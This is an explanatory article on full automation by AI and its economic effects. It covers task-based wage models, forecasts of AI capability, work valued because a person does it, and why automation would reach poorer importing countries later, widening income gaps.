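# Full automation by AI and the options for workers in countries without frontier developers

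## Full automation and the countries that would import it

Full automation is a hypothetical state of the economy in which machines can do every economically useful task, mental and physical, at least as cheaply as people can. People who study AI disagree about whether it will ever arrive and how close an economy could get to it. If it did arrive, most countries would have to buy the technology from abroad, because the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic) are mostly in the United States and China. A call-centre worker in Manila or a paralegal in Lyon could then lose a job to a machine whose owners live in California, and the Philippine or French government would have to support that worker from whatever income it could still tax.

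### What the term covers

Most automation so far has been partial. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Output per worker rises and three jobs are lost, but the shop still has to employ someone. Under full automation, a machine could also oversee the kiosks and stock the shelves for no more than the employee's wage.

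Automating mental work alone would fall well short of full automation. Software might draft every contract and keep every set of accounts while people still laid bricks and lifted patients. Much of the discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI) concerns only mental work. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) defines AGI as AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains. To treat human labour as fully replaceable, Korinek adds a separate assumption that capable robots follow soon after. He thinks robots that can do any human task will probably take longer than five years, though AGI might help to design them. *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI* (2025), an opinion piece in the Australian publication The Strategist, uses the same term for AI that outperforms people at any economically useful task. Whether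 a forecast of AGI is also a forecast of full automation therefore depends on the definition used.

Korinek models full automation by changing one term in the production function. In the industrial economy, output is Y = A F(K, L), where technology A multiplies what capital K and labour L produce together. After AGI and robots, it becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M stands for machines, meaning computing power plus robots. Adding M to L assumes that an extra unit of machine work does exactly what an extra unit of human work does. Factories can also produce more machines far faster than a population can grow. The effect on wages depends on how fast machines accumulate and what they cost.

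The definition concerns what machines could do at a given price, not what people would let them do. A country might keep human judges by law, and audiences will presumably keep paying to watch human athletes. The Strategist also cites the economist Daniel Susskind, who argues that people may value some goods because a person made them. Such work could outlast full automation, but Susskind is unsure how many decently paid jobs it would provide.

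Full automation would probably lower the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers. It would probably also raise the income of those who own compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The fewer rivals they had, the more of that income would be AI rent, the profit an AI owner earns above what it would earn under full competition. If a month of automated bookkeeping costs $20 to supply, including normal profit, and the developer can charge $100 because no rival is as good, then $80 is rent.

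### Hosts and importers

A host country is one where the owners of frontier developers are based and where the profits accrue. An importing country buys its advanced AI from foreign firms. The location of laboratories and data centres is a poor guide to whether a country is a host or an importer. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, but Google bought the company in 2014, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is American. Britain can tax the researchers' salaries and any profit the company records in Britain, but the profit on a model that Google sells in Brazil belongs to Alphabet's shareholders, only some of whom are British. Judged by who receives the income that used to be wages, Britain is an importer, though it has unusual advantages in talent and expertise.

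Buying AI from abroad need not make a country poorer. Most countries imported their first computers and gained from them, and a factory can use bought-in software to cut its defect rate without ever training a model. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (roughly, "The winners from AI growth may not be only China and the US"; 冷眸, 2026) describes an October 2026 Financial Times survey of 94 economists, in which 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity from AI within ten years. But most of those economists did not expect AI to cause lasting unemployment overall. Their optimism is therefore about a world where people still earn wages, and is little evidence of what would happen if most people did not.

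An importer's potential losses depend on how its people earn their income and how its government raises revenue. Rich economies with large welfare states, such as Germany and Denmark, have high wages, which make automation worth buying early. They also have the administrative systems to pay benefits to people who lose their jobs. But taxes on wages and on wage earners' spending fund much of the welfare state, so job losses would increase spending on benefits while reducing the revenue that funds them.

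Middle-income exporters sell labour-intensive goods and services, produced by workers who earn less than workers in the customers' countries. Workers in the Philippines answer calls for American companies, and workers in Vietnam assemble electronics and sew clothes. These countries could lose jobs even if no local firm adopts AI, because customers abroad can automate the work and cancel their contracts.

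In low-income countries such as Malawi and Niger, most people farm or work informally, outside registered and taxed employment. Few hold jobs that software could take immediately, and very low wages make it uneconomical to replace workers with machines. These countries would later lose a route out of poverty. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI concentrates rents in the most developed economies and weakens the paths to fast growth that developing countries followed in the twentieth century. Governments in low-income countries also collect the least tax, so they have the least to distribute. Some countries fit more than one description. India, for example, exports software services and has an enormous farm workforce.

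### What AI can do in late 2026, and what forecasters expect

AI agents, systems that carry out a long string of steps on a computer by themselves, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The nonprofit METR rates tasks by how long people need for them and then checks which ones the models can complete. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace it would grow tenfold in a year.

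AI's gains are largest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave models its own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the best models. A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two strongest on Epoch's index of capabilities, and none met the standard for an employee. Still, an earlier attempt by one Epoch researcher to hand over his own job had failed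 on every task, so it is fairly clear that models are improving at this work.

Automation of physical work has moved more slowly. Tawil notes that reliable self-driving systems took more than two decades to develop, and lists construction and food service among the jobs likely to be safe for the immediate future.

AI's effect on employment is so far hard to see. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) call the labour-market effects small and somewhat mixed, and find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. They completed most of that analysis in June. Tawil cites a much-discussed American finding that employment fell 16% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Karger and colleagues report that researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it had no strong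 link to whether the employer had adopted AI, so it may have other causes.

Forecasts range from upheaval within about a year to hardly any departure from trend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is near the early end. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself.

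That is striking evidence, but it comes from one company, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. Lifland and colleagues also admit that their own model had not anticipated the speed-up. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. They were right to update, but a forecast that can change so much in three months could change again. The forecast also concerns what AI could do in mental work, and gives no date for robots that can harvest cassava.

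Economists expect far less growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median forecast in each group was that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year, a little above official projections. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. In that scenario, they still expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force, against about 62% now. They attributed roughly half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

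These respondents' "moderate" scenario for 2030 had AI doing almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and METR's week-long tasks suggest that 2026 models are already a good part of the way there. There is no comparable result for the scenario's robots, which wash dishes as fast as people do. Faster progress alone would not change economists' minds. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to it, and much less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that about 80% of each group in a spring 2026 survey thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like that of 2026.

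### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

Tawil sorts the argument about jobs into three camps. One camp, the alarmed, thinks AI will replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. For this to happen, AI must become able to do most white-collar tasks, employers must adopt it quickly, and new jobs must fail to make up for those lost. The alarmed can support the first condition with a test OpenAI built from tasks that took professionals seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the output of GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, as good as or better than the human work 83% of the time.

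Others expect the same changes to take several decades. They cite a test made up of multi-day freelance projects, on which the best system in March 2026 matched human quality about 4% of the time. This score and the other side's are both old by the standards of the field. Those who expect slower change have a better argument about reliability and organisation, which does not depend on any one model. If a system is right 99% of the time and nobody knows which 1% is wrong, someone may still have to check everything. Organisations can also be slow to adapt, and it took more than forty years to reorganise factories around electricity.

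Optimists expect AI to create more work than it destroys. Some, like the investor Marc Andreessen, trust the market to bring this about. Others, like the economist David Autor, think it possible if institutions steer AI towards uses that make workers more valuable. One way AI could create work is by making goods cheaper or firms more profitable, which leaves people with more money to spend on things that need human labour, such as care, building and hospitality.

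That last argument is weaker for an importing country. Its consumers do benefit from lower prices, but if the AI's owner is foreign, the extra profit may not reach the country, and some of the new spending on carers and builders then happens in the owner's country instead. Tawil writes mainly about the United States, where consumers and owners are in the same economy and the problem hardly arises.

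Tawil traces the split to disagreements over how fast AI will improve and spread, and how strongly it will create new jobs. He adds that each camp could be right in turn. Slow adoption might prove the patient camp right for years, until a breakthrough removed the obstacle. None of the three camps quite forecasts full automation, since even the alarmed camp, as Tawil describes it, is talking about office work.

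### Why a sceptical government might still care

Even a government that thinks full automation is fantasy has reason to consider these issues, because partial automation, without robots or AGI, could reduce its tax revenue. Suppose an insurer in Warsaw replaces 200 of its 1,000 claims handlers with a system it licenses from an American developer. Part of what it used to pay in wages, which Poland taxes, becomes a fee to a foreign company, which Poland may not be able to tax. Korinek argues more generally that the policy challenges he describes keep the same direction even if full AGI does not come soon.

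Even a sceptic's estimate of 14% is high enough to justify preparing, since a finance ministry would plan for a banking collapse it considered that likely. The economists' central estimate for the rapid scenario is not catastrophic, but they were very unsure of it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, gives their 80% range for American labour force participation in 2050 as 45.5% to 61%. Preparation is also slow, because countries take years to renegotiate tax treaties and a public investment fund needs time to grow before it can pay anyone much.

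The Strategist goes further and urges all countries to start considering new economic models now. A sceptic need not agree, because measures designed for a world without work can do damage while work is still plentiful. The economists in the survey expected a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, to lower American labour force participation by two percentage points.

That is a reason to start with steps that are cheap and useful in any case. Tawil finds that even most of those who advise patience want governments to be ready in case adoption speeds up. He recommends that the US government collect better data on how firms use AI and run trials of training and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who find a new job at a lower wage. An importing country would also want statistics on how much its firms pay foreign AI suppliers each year and how fast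 that sum is growing relative to the national wage bill.

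## What happens to wages when machines can do every job

In the usual economic models of full automation, a country's total wage bill rises while machines take over the first tasks, then falls, sometimes within a few years, when people have only a few tasks left. The reason is easiest to see in an economy without foreign trade, where the workers and the owners of the machines live in the same country.

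### Why the remaining tasks become more valuable

Most products require many different tasks. Better record-keeping won't let a hospital operate on more patients if it is short of surgeons. Economists call such tasks complements, because more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model automation by dividing work into tasks much smaller than the duties in a job description, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. At that level, they argue, new occupations involve no new tasks. Someone who writes prompts for an AI model states a goal, drafts, reads and judges the result, all of which people did long before AI. The usual reply that new jobs will always turn up does not help here, because a machine that can do all the small tasks can do any job that combines them.

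Machines take over tasks in order of how much computing each one needs. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of machinery (capital), L the number of workers and A the level of technology. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, is 0.5, output is

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

for as long as labour is scarcer than machinery. With A = 1, one unit of labour and ten units of machinery, Korinek and Suh's equations give the following:

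| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first nearly all the gain from automation goes to workers. Machinery is plentiful, so automated tasks get done in large quantities. The tasks that still need people limit total output, which makes an extra hour of human work worth a lot. But workers whose tasks are automated move into the tasks that remain, and this crowding eventually lowers wages more than the gain in productivity raises them. In the table, the wage peaks when machines can do about 70% of tasks. Between 80% and full automation, output rises by a seventh while the wage falls by nearly three-quarters.

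Automating the last ten percentage points of tasks hardly affects wages. Once machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, the work only humans can do is too little to occupy everybody, so some people go back to tasks that machines do equally well and earn what a machine would earn.

### Why wages can rise for years and then collapse

The table assumes a fixed stock of machinery. In a real economy, automation makes machinery more profitable, so people build more of it, and that makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe the path of wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four versions of it.

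In the "business as usual" version, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Investment easily keeps up, and output and wages both rise by about 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries for a century. Two other versions assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity, so machines can do all of them after 20 years or after five. In the 20-year version, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year version, they collapse after about three years. In the fourth version, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks to people. Wages collapse there too, but recover around the ninth year, when machinery has become plentiful enough for labour to be scarce again.

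No amount of saving prevents the collapse in wages if automation is complete. More machinery makes workers' labor more valuable as long as people must still do even a few tasks. Once machines can do every task, additional machinery only replaces labor, and the wage equals A, the output from one more unit of machinery. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4, and they set A at 0.5, so wages fall to roughly a third of their starting level.

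Output, meanwhile, grows very fast, because machines now make machines without waiting for people. The long-run growth rate is

g = (A − ρ − δ)/η

where A is what a unit of machinery produces in a year, ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, and δ is the share of machinery that wears out each year. The last symbol, η, is a risk-aversion parameter, and a higher value means that households care more about steady consumption and invest less for later. With Korinek and Suh's values, g = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2 = 0.36/2 = 0.18, or 18% a year. An economy growing that fast doubles about every four years.

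This is far above the 3.5% a year that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected even with rapid AI progress. Most of the difference comes from the assumption about A. If a unit of machinery produced 0.3 a year instead of 0.5, the same formula would give 8%.

The formula also implies that, even when some tasks always remain for people, wages keep rising only if the human share of tasks shrinks by less than g each year. With these values, wages rise fastest when 9% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and they collapse when more than 18% are. A country could therefore automate too fast for its workers' good without ever reaching full automation.

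Two of the model's simplifications matter a lot for workers. Korinek and Suh give all the labour and all the machinery to one representative household, which gets richer even as its wage collapses. A real worker who owns no shares would just lose the wage. They also hold A constant in these simulations. The wage equals A after full automation, so if AI speeds up research and raises A, wages can start growing again. In an extension where machines do much of the research, wages grow at an accelerating rate. Korinek and Suh expect scarce natural resources to limit this growth eventually, but they do not model the two effects together.

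### The wage settles at the cost of a replacement

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers a later stage, when AI can do all work and the compute to run it keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, in which he includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and, possibly, academic economics.

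Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If only people did one of these tasks, their fixed number would limit how much a growing stock of machines could produce, and the gain from putting some compute on the task would grow until somebody did so. Supplementary work may stay with people permanently, because enough workers want to do it and their wages are too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

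Suppose the compute needed to do an accountant's work for a year rents for $30,000. If she asks for $40,000, her employer will rent the compute instead. If she earns $20,000, another firm can save money by hiring her for a little more rather than renting compute, and this competition pushes her pay up towards $30,000. Her wage therefore converges to the cost of the compute that could replace her. For someone in supplementary work that machines have not taken over, the cost of replacement compute is a ceiling, and the actual wage is below it.

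In an economy with 1,000 such accountants, wages total $30 million a year. If compute also earns $30 million, the labour share is 50%. If the amount of compute grows tenfold and its rental price stays the same, compute earns $300 million and the labour share falls to 9%. After another hundredfold increase, compute earns $30 billion and the labour share is 0.1%, although no accountant's pay has fallen. Before full automation, more machines made each accountant more productive. After it, more machines add to total output without changing hers.

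In practice the labour share could take a long time to start falling. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹, using a 2023 estimate. By those figures the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Four billion workers at 10¹⁷ each would have 400,000 times the computers' capacity. Restrepo's long-run ceiling for compute is 10⁵⁴, which would make human work negligible, but getting even part of the way there would require an enormous number of machines. AI may need far less computing than a brain does for the same job, in which case machines would overtake people sooner and wages would settle at a lower level.

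How wages change on the way to full automation depends on whether compute or capable software is scarce. If software can already do a job but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages move smoothly. If compute is plentiful but software is still limited, each breakthrough can cut the pay of a whole occupation at once, while people whose work the software cannot yet do would earn large premiums.

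Restrepo also proves that total wages would not fall below their level before AI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He imagines moving a small group of workers into a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. If they could produce more there than they earn outside, the move would raise total output. But in competitive markets no such move can raise total output, so workers must earn at least as much outside the zone as they could produce inside it.

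The proof assumes that the economy started with no compute and that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In Korinek and Suh's model, each worker starts with 4.6 units of machinery. After full automation a unit of machinery rents for 0.5, so equipping one worker in the old way would cost 2.3. A worker with that machinery produced only about 2.1 at the start, so the zone could not cover the rent, let alone pay wages. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails when the zone has to compete with AI firms for other inputs, though he expects AI to make some of those inputs more plentiful. Most people today work with equipment, buildings and electricity that an AI firm might also want, so his result offers them little reassurance.

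### Who would receive the income instead

Most of the income would go to the owners of machines because there would be so many machines, even if each earned only an ordinary return. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns for a while after a burst of automation, because data centres take time to build. Investors then build more of them until compute earns the same as any other capital. The adjustment could last long enough to make the early owners very rich.

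A fixed supply of chips might not keep earning a high return either. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) compares two cases. In one, better technology lets the same chips do more and more work, and the extra income from owning them shrinks almost to nothing. In the other, computing capacity stays scarce however good the technology gets, so buyers keep bidding against each other and the owners keep their gains. Which case applies depends on whether demand for computing grows faster than the capacity to supply it.

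These calculations assume that AI developers compete, so they leave out AI rent. If a developer without close rivals charged $45,000 instead of $30,000 to do the accountant's work, her wage could be higher too, but everyone who bought accounting would pay more.

Factories can make more robots and power stations, but not more land, minerals or sunlight. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10% of national income to their model, its owners' income grows in step with output, and growth eventually stops because the extra machines have too little of the resource to work with. Workers do worse than in the model without it. In the business-as-usual version, wages peak after about ten years instead of rising for ever. After 25 years labour is no scarcer than machinery, even though some tasks still need people. With the original values for saving and depreciation, the wage approaches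 0.14, compared with 0.5 without the fixed resource.

Governments have an obvious interest in taxing land and mines, which cannot move abroad. But Song shows that whether the owners of these assets gain from automation depends on what people do with the money they save on cheaper goods. Suppose that making automated goods uses 60 of an economy's 100 units of resources, and then technology doubles what each unit can produce. If people buy 50% more of the goods, production needs only 45 units. The other 15 are free for other uses, and people bid up the price of land. If they buy three times as much, production needs 90 units and land becomes cheaper. Song's model shows that cheap AI by itself is not enough to make land expensive, though it probably understates the demand for land and minerals because it has only one fixed good and ignores what production itself uses.

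### When a lower labour share goes with higher pay

The labour share in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, but wages still rose. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that the fall helped raise them. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so if automation cuts the share by 5% but raises output per worker by 10%, the average wage rises.

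They prove that, in a competitive economy, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. The table above is consistent with this result. With ten units of machinery per worker, the wage peaks at a labour share of 65%. With 100 units, the same equations put the peak at 55%. A country with more machinery per worker can therefore automate further before wages start to fall.

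Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above the level that is best for wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. They estimate that a 1% fall in the US share would raise the average wage there by about 2.4%, and that the falling share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries as a group, the share rose slightly after 1995, which they think held wages back.

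These estimates of how far a country is from its peak are not very precise, because they depend on the unit used to measure capital. The formula behind them contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which is large if one counts capital in dollars but negative if one counts it in thousands of dollars.

Even if the estimates are right, they do not extend to full automation, because they describe small changes in economies where workers receive more than half of national income and firms cannot produce without them. If the labour share fell from 60% to 3%, output per worker would have to grow twentyfold to keep the average wage where it was. Autor and Kausik also exclude falls in the labour share caused by firms gaining market power. They would expect greater market power to lower wages directly, so their result does not cover a fall that comes from AI rent.

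### Getting close without arriving

An economy might approach full automation for decades and never reach it. Edhan and Hellman (October 2026) work out the conditions under which labour income would disappear during that approach in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. Labour income falls as fewer tasks need people, but it can rise if better AI tools make people more productive in the tasks they keep or if more capital makes their work more valuable. It disappears if the first effect keeps exceeding the other two combined and the cumulative gap grows without limit.

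If the human share of tasks shrinks by 10% a year, while better tools add 5% a year to labour income and extra capital adds 3%, labour income falls by about 2% a year and eventually disappears. If better tools add 8% instead, labour income grows by about 1% a year, even though people do a smaller and smaller share of the tasks.

Edhan and Hellman find that the accumulation of AI workers lowers labour income only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and human workers is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. If α is one third, the threshold is 3. In Korinek's production function, full automation means that machines and people simply add together, which makes the elasticity infinite and therefore above the threshold whatever α is. The cases in which Edhan and Hellman find that labour income does not fall therefore depend on people remaining different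 from machines in some useful way.

Pay in the surviving jobs could be misleading. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job disappears only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If jobs have five core tasks each and machines can do 90% of tasks, machines can do all five in 59% of jobs, and the other 41% still employ someone. When machines can do 99% of tasks, only about 5% of jobs still do. Average pay in those jobs might be rising the whole time because the workers have very good tools, so a government that tracked only the earnings of people in work could miss the collapse of labour income.

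A collapse in labour income would not necessarily stop automation. Edhan and Hellman point out that workers' savings help pay for investment, so replacing workers too quickly could leave too little money for further automation. Past a point they call breakaway, however, the owners of machines save enough to finance further automation themselves.

### Work that people value because a person does it

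All of these results weaken if customers insist on a human doing the work. The economist Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects rich countries to shift their spending towards what he calls the relational sector. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defined it as goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as the arts. Like the optimists in Tawil's account, he expects the money people save on cheaper goods to pay for such work. A similar shift reduced farming from about 40% of American workers in 1900 to under 2% now, because people spent their extra income on other things as they grew richer.

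In one experiment, Imas and a co-author had people bid for art prints. People bid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-made print. This supports Imas's view that buyers see AI work as something anyone could reproduce. The experiment is much weaker evidence about nursing, where patients may care more about getting well than about having something exclusive.

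Restrepo takes the opposite view of care work. He assumes that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI diagnosis for a sick child because it didn't come from a human doctor. If he is right, the pay of doctors and therapists has a ceiling too, but that ceiling would disappear for workers serving any customers who would refuse the machine at any price.

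Society could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs, such as priest and judge, that people keep even after machines can do them as well. They find that wages can keep growing if there are enough of these jobs. A government could go further and slow automation. In their 20-year scenario, wages grow steadily instead of collapsing if a planner begins slowing automation after year 14. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually almost all of the economy's potential output is lost.

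Imas claims only that human-only work would stop the labour share from falling to zero, not that it would keep the share where it is. The most careful reply, the economist Philip Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), begins by strengthening Imas's case. Suppose machine-made goods can give a person at most ten units of satisfaction and human performances at most one. If machine-made goods become plentiful enough, doubling them again adds almost nothing, and people would rather buy a concert ticket. The labour share could then rise towards 100%, even though nobody needs human work to live well.

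He doubts this will happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would one day receive most of national income, since people can use only so many horses and yurts. Instead, later generations got cars and telephones. Nobody else can make Coca-Cola's original drink, but its share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth now because other firms brought out new drinks. Advanced AI would presumably invent new products faster than people ever have.

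Human company also takes time, which stays scarce however rich people become. Some passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and would not switch back even if the driver's services were free. People could also come to prefer automated alternatives to human teachers and guides once those alternatives are good enough.

Imas has a fair answer about the size of the sector today. The parts he lists employ nearly 50 million Americans, whereas Forethought's figure for wages in arts, entertainment and recreation is under 0.6% of GDP. But most of those 50 million have jobs that machines cannot yet do, and nobody knows how many customers would still choose human workers if machines could do those jobs. Trammell has the better argument about the long run, because Imas's evidence comes mostly from what rich people buy now, which cannot include products that do not exist yet.

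Trammell admits that some human work, such as professional sport, may keep its value indefinitely. But the labour share of national income could then settle below 5%, or stay higher only because of the earnings of a few stars. In either case, most people's wages would make up a very small part of national income.

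## Why automation would reach poorer countries later

A firm replaces a worker with a machine only if the machine does the work more cheaply, so the same machine can be worth using in one country but not in another. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving by its grantmaker Rafael Latham-Proença, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000.

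### From relative cost to years of delay

Wages alone exaggerate the difference in labor costs between rich and poor countries. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, the technical note behind the essay, Latham-Proença (2026) points out that a Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's wage but process fewer accounts in a year. An employer cares about the cost of each set of accounts. Suppose the Seattle accountant earns $60,000 and completes 240 sets a year, or $250 each, while the Malawian accountant earns $2,000 and completes 32, or $62.50 each. The Malawian accountant's wage is a thirtieth of the Seattle accountant's, but each set of accounts costs a quarter as much.

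Machines also tend to cost more to use in poor countries. Firms there pay higher interest, lose working hours to power cuts, have trouble getting dollars to pay foreign suppliers and have fewer engineers to maintain equipment. If all this made automated accounting 2.5 times as expensive in Malawi as in Seattle, Malawi's relative cost disadvantage would be 4 × 2.5 = 10.

Firms in Seattle start to automate when the machine's cost there falls to $250 a set. At that moment it costs $625 in Malawi, where a person still does the work for $62.50. If the cost halves every three years, it will be about $313 after three years, $156 after six and $78 after nine, and it will reach $62.50 at the end of the tenth. The general formula is

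D = h × log₂(R)

where D is the adoption lag, meaning the number of years by which a country's use of AI in production trails that of the leading economies. The time machine costs take to halve is h, and R is the relative cost disadvantage. The logarithm counts the halvings needed, which is 3.3 for a tenfold disadvantage, and 3 × 3.3 is about ten years. With the raw wage gap of 30 in place of the gap in cost per set, R would be 75 and the lag almost 19 years.

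In the formula, the delay between the two countries is the same however difficult the task is. Firms in both countries automate harder tasks later, so the poorer country follows the richer one's whole path D years behind. A very fast AI boom would also reach poor countries sooner, because faster progress shortens the delay. If machine costs halved every year, a tenfold disadvantage would delay automation by only 3.3 years.

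Latham-Proença leaves one cause of delay out of the formula. AI is better at mental work than at physical work, and banking, law and software make up much of the American economy, whereas Mali depends more on farming and mining. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in high-income countries. Those figures don't include robots, so the difference would shrink as physical work became automatable.

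### What earlier technologies suggest

Nobody has measured R for AI, so Latham-Proença checks his ten-year figure against the spread of earlier technologies. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri estimated how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries over two centuries. The internet reached the fastest countries about three years after its invention and the slowest about nine years after, a difference of six years. The difference was also about six years for personal computers and about eight for mobile phones.

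These numbers measure only when a technology arrives. Comin and Mestieri also measured how heavily countries used each technology once they had it, and found that average use outside the West was 47% of the Western level. Arrival times have converged over two centuries, but the gap in use has widened. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to that gap. Latham-Proença therefore adds a few years to the six or eight, and takes lags of 15 or 20 years seriously.

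ChatGPT has followed the same pattern. The World Bank reports that middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But by April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. Automated warehouses would probably spread more slowly, because they need expensive machines and steady power, while a chatbot runs on a phone that people already own.

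Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, doubts that the lag would be fixed. He argues that many poor countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. The few that caught up began with low-wage exports and reinvested the earnings, and AI could close that route by automating the low-wage work. Latham-Proença concedes that his assumption of full but delayed adoption is probably too optimistic. He sees some hope that AI could supply missing expertise, for example to a Nigerian chemical plant that cannot find enough engineers.

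Andersen's argument is stronger. According to the World Bank, 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa still had no regular electricity in 2024, more than a century after the first power stations were built. Expert advice from an AI model would help the chemical plant, but the plant would still need a reliable grid.

### How a fixed delay becomes a widening gap

A ten-year delay costs little when the leaders grow slowly. If their incomes rise by 2% a year, a country on the same path ten years behind has an income about 1.2 times smaller. If they rise by 18% a year, the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, the same ten years make a difference of about six times. Dividing six by 1.2 leaves roughly five, which is the part of the gap that comes from faster growth. Latham-Proença writes this as

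gap = e^(B × D)

where B is the extra growth from automation. In his central scenario B is 18% − 2% = 16%, or 0.16, and D is 10, so the gap is e^1.6 = 4.95.

The fivefold gap means that 25 years after rapid automation begins in the leading economies, average income in low- and middle-income countries other than China would be a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Under Latham-Proença's equations, average income there would still rise from $4,200 to about $22,000, but without the delay it would reach about $108,000.

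The gap is much smaller if automation stops before it is complete. The formula gives these results for different lags:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated | Extra growth per year | Gap with a 5-year lag | Gap with a 10-year lag | Gap with a 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.7 points | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 10.1 points | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 16 points | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |

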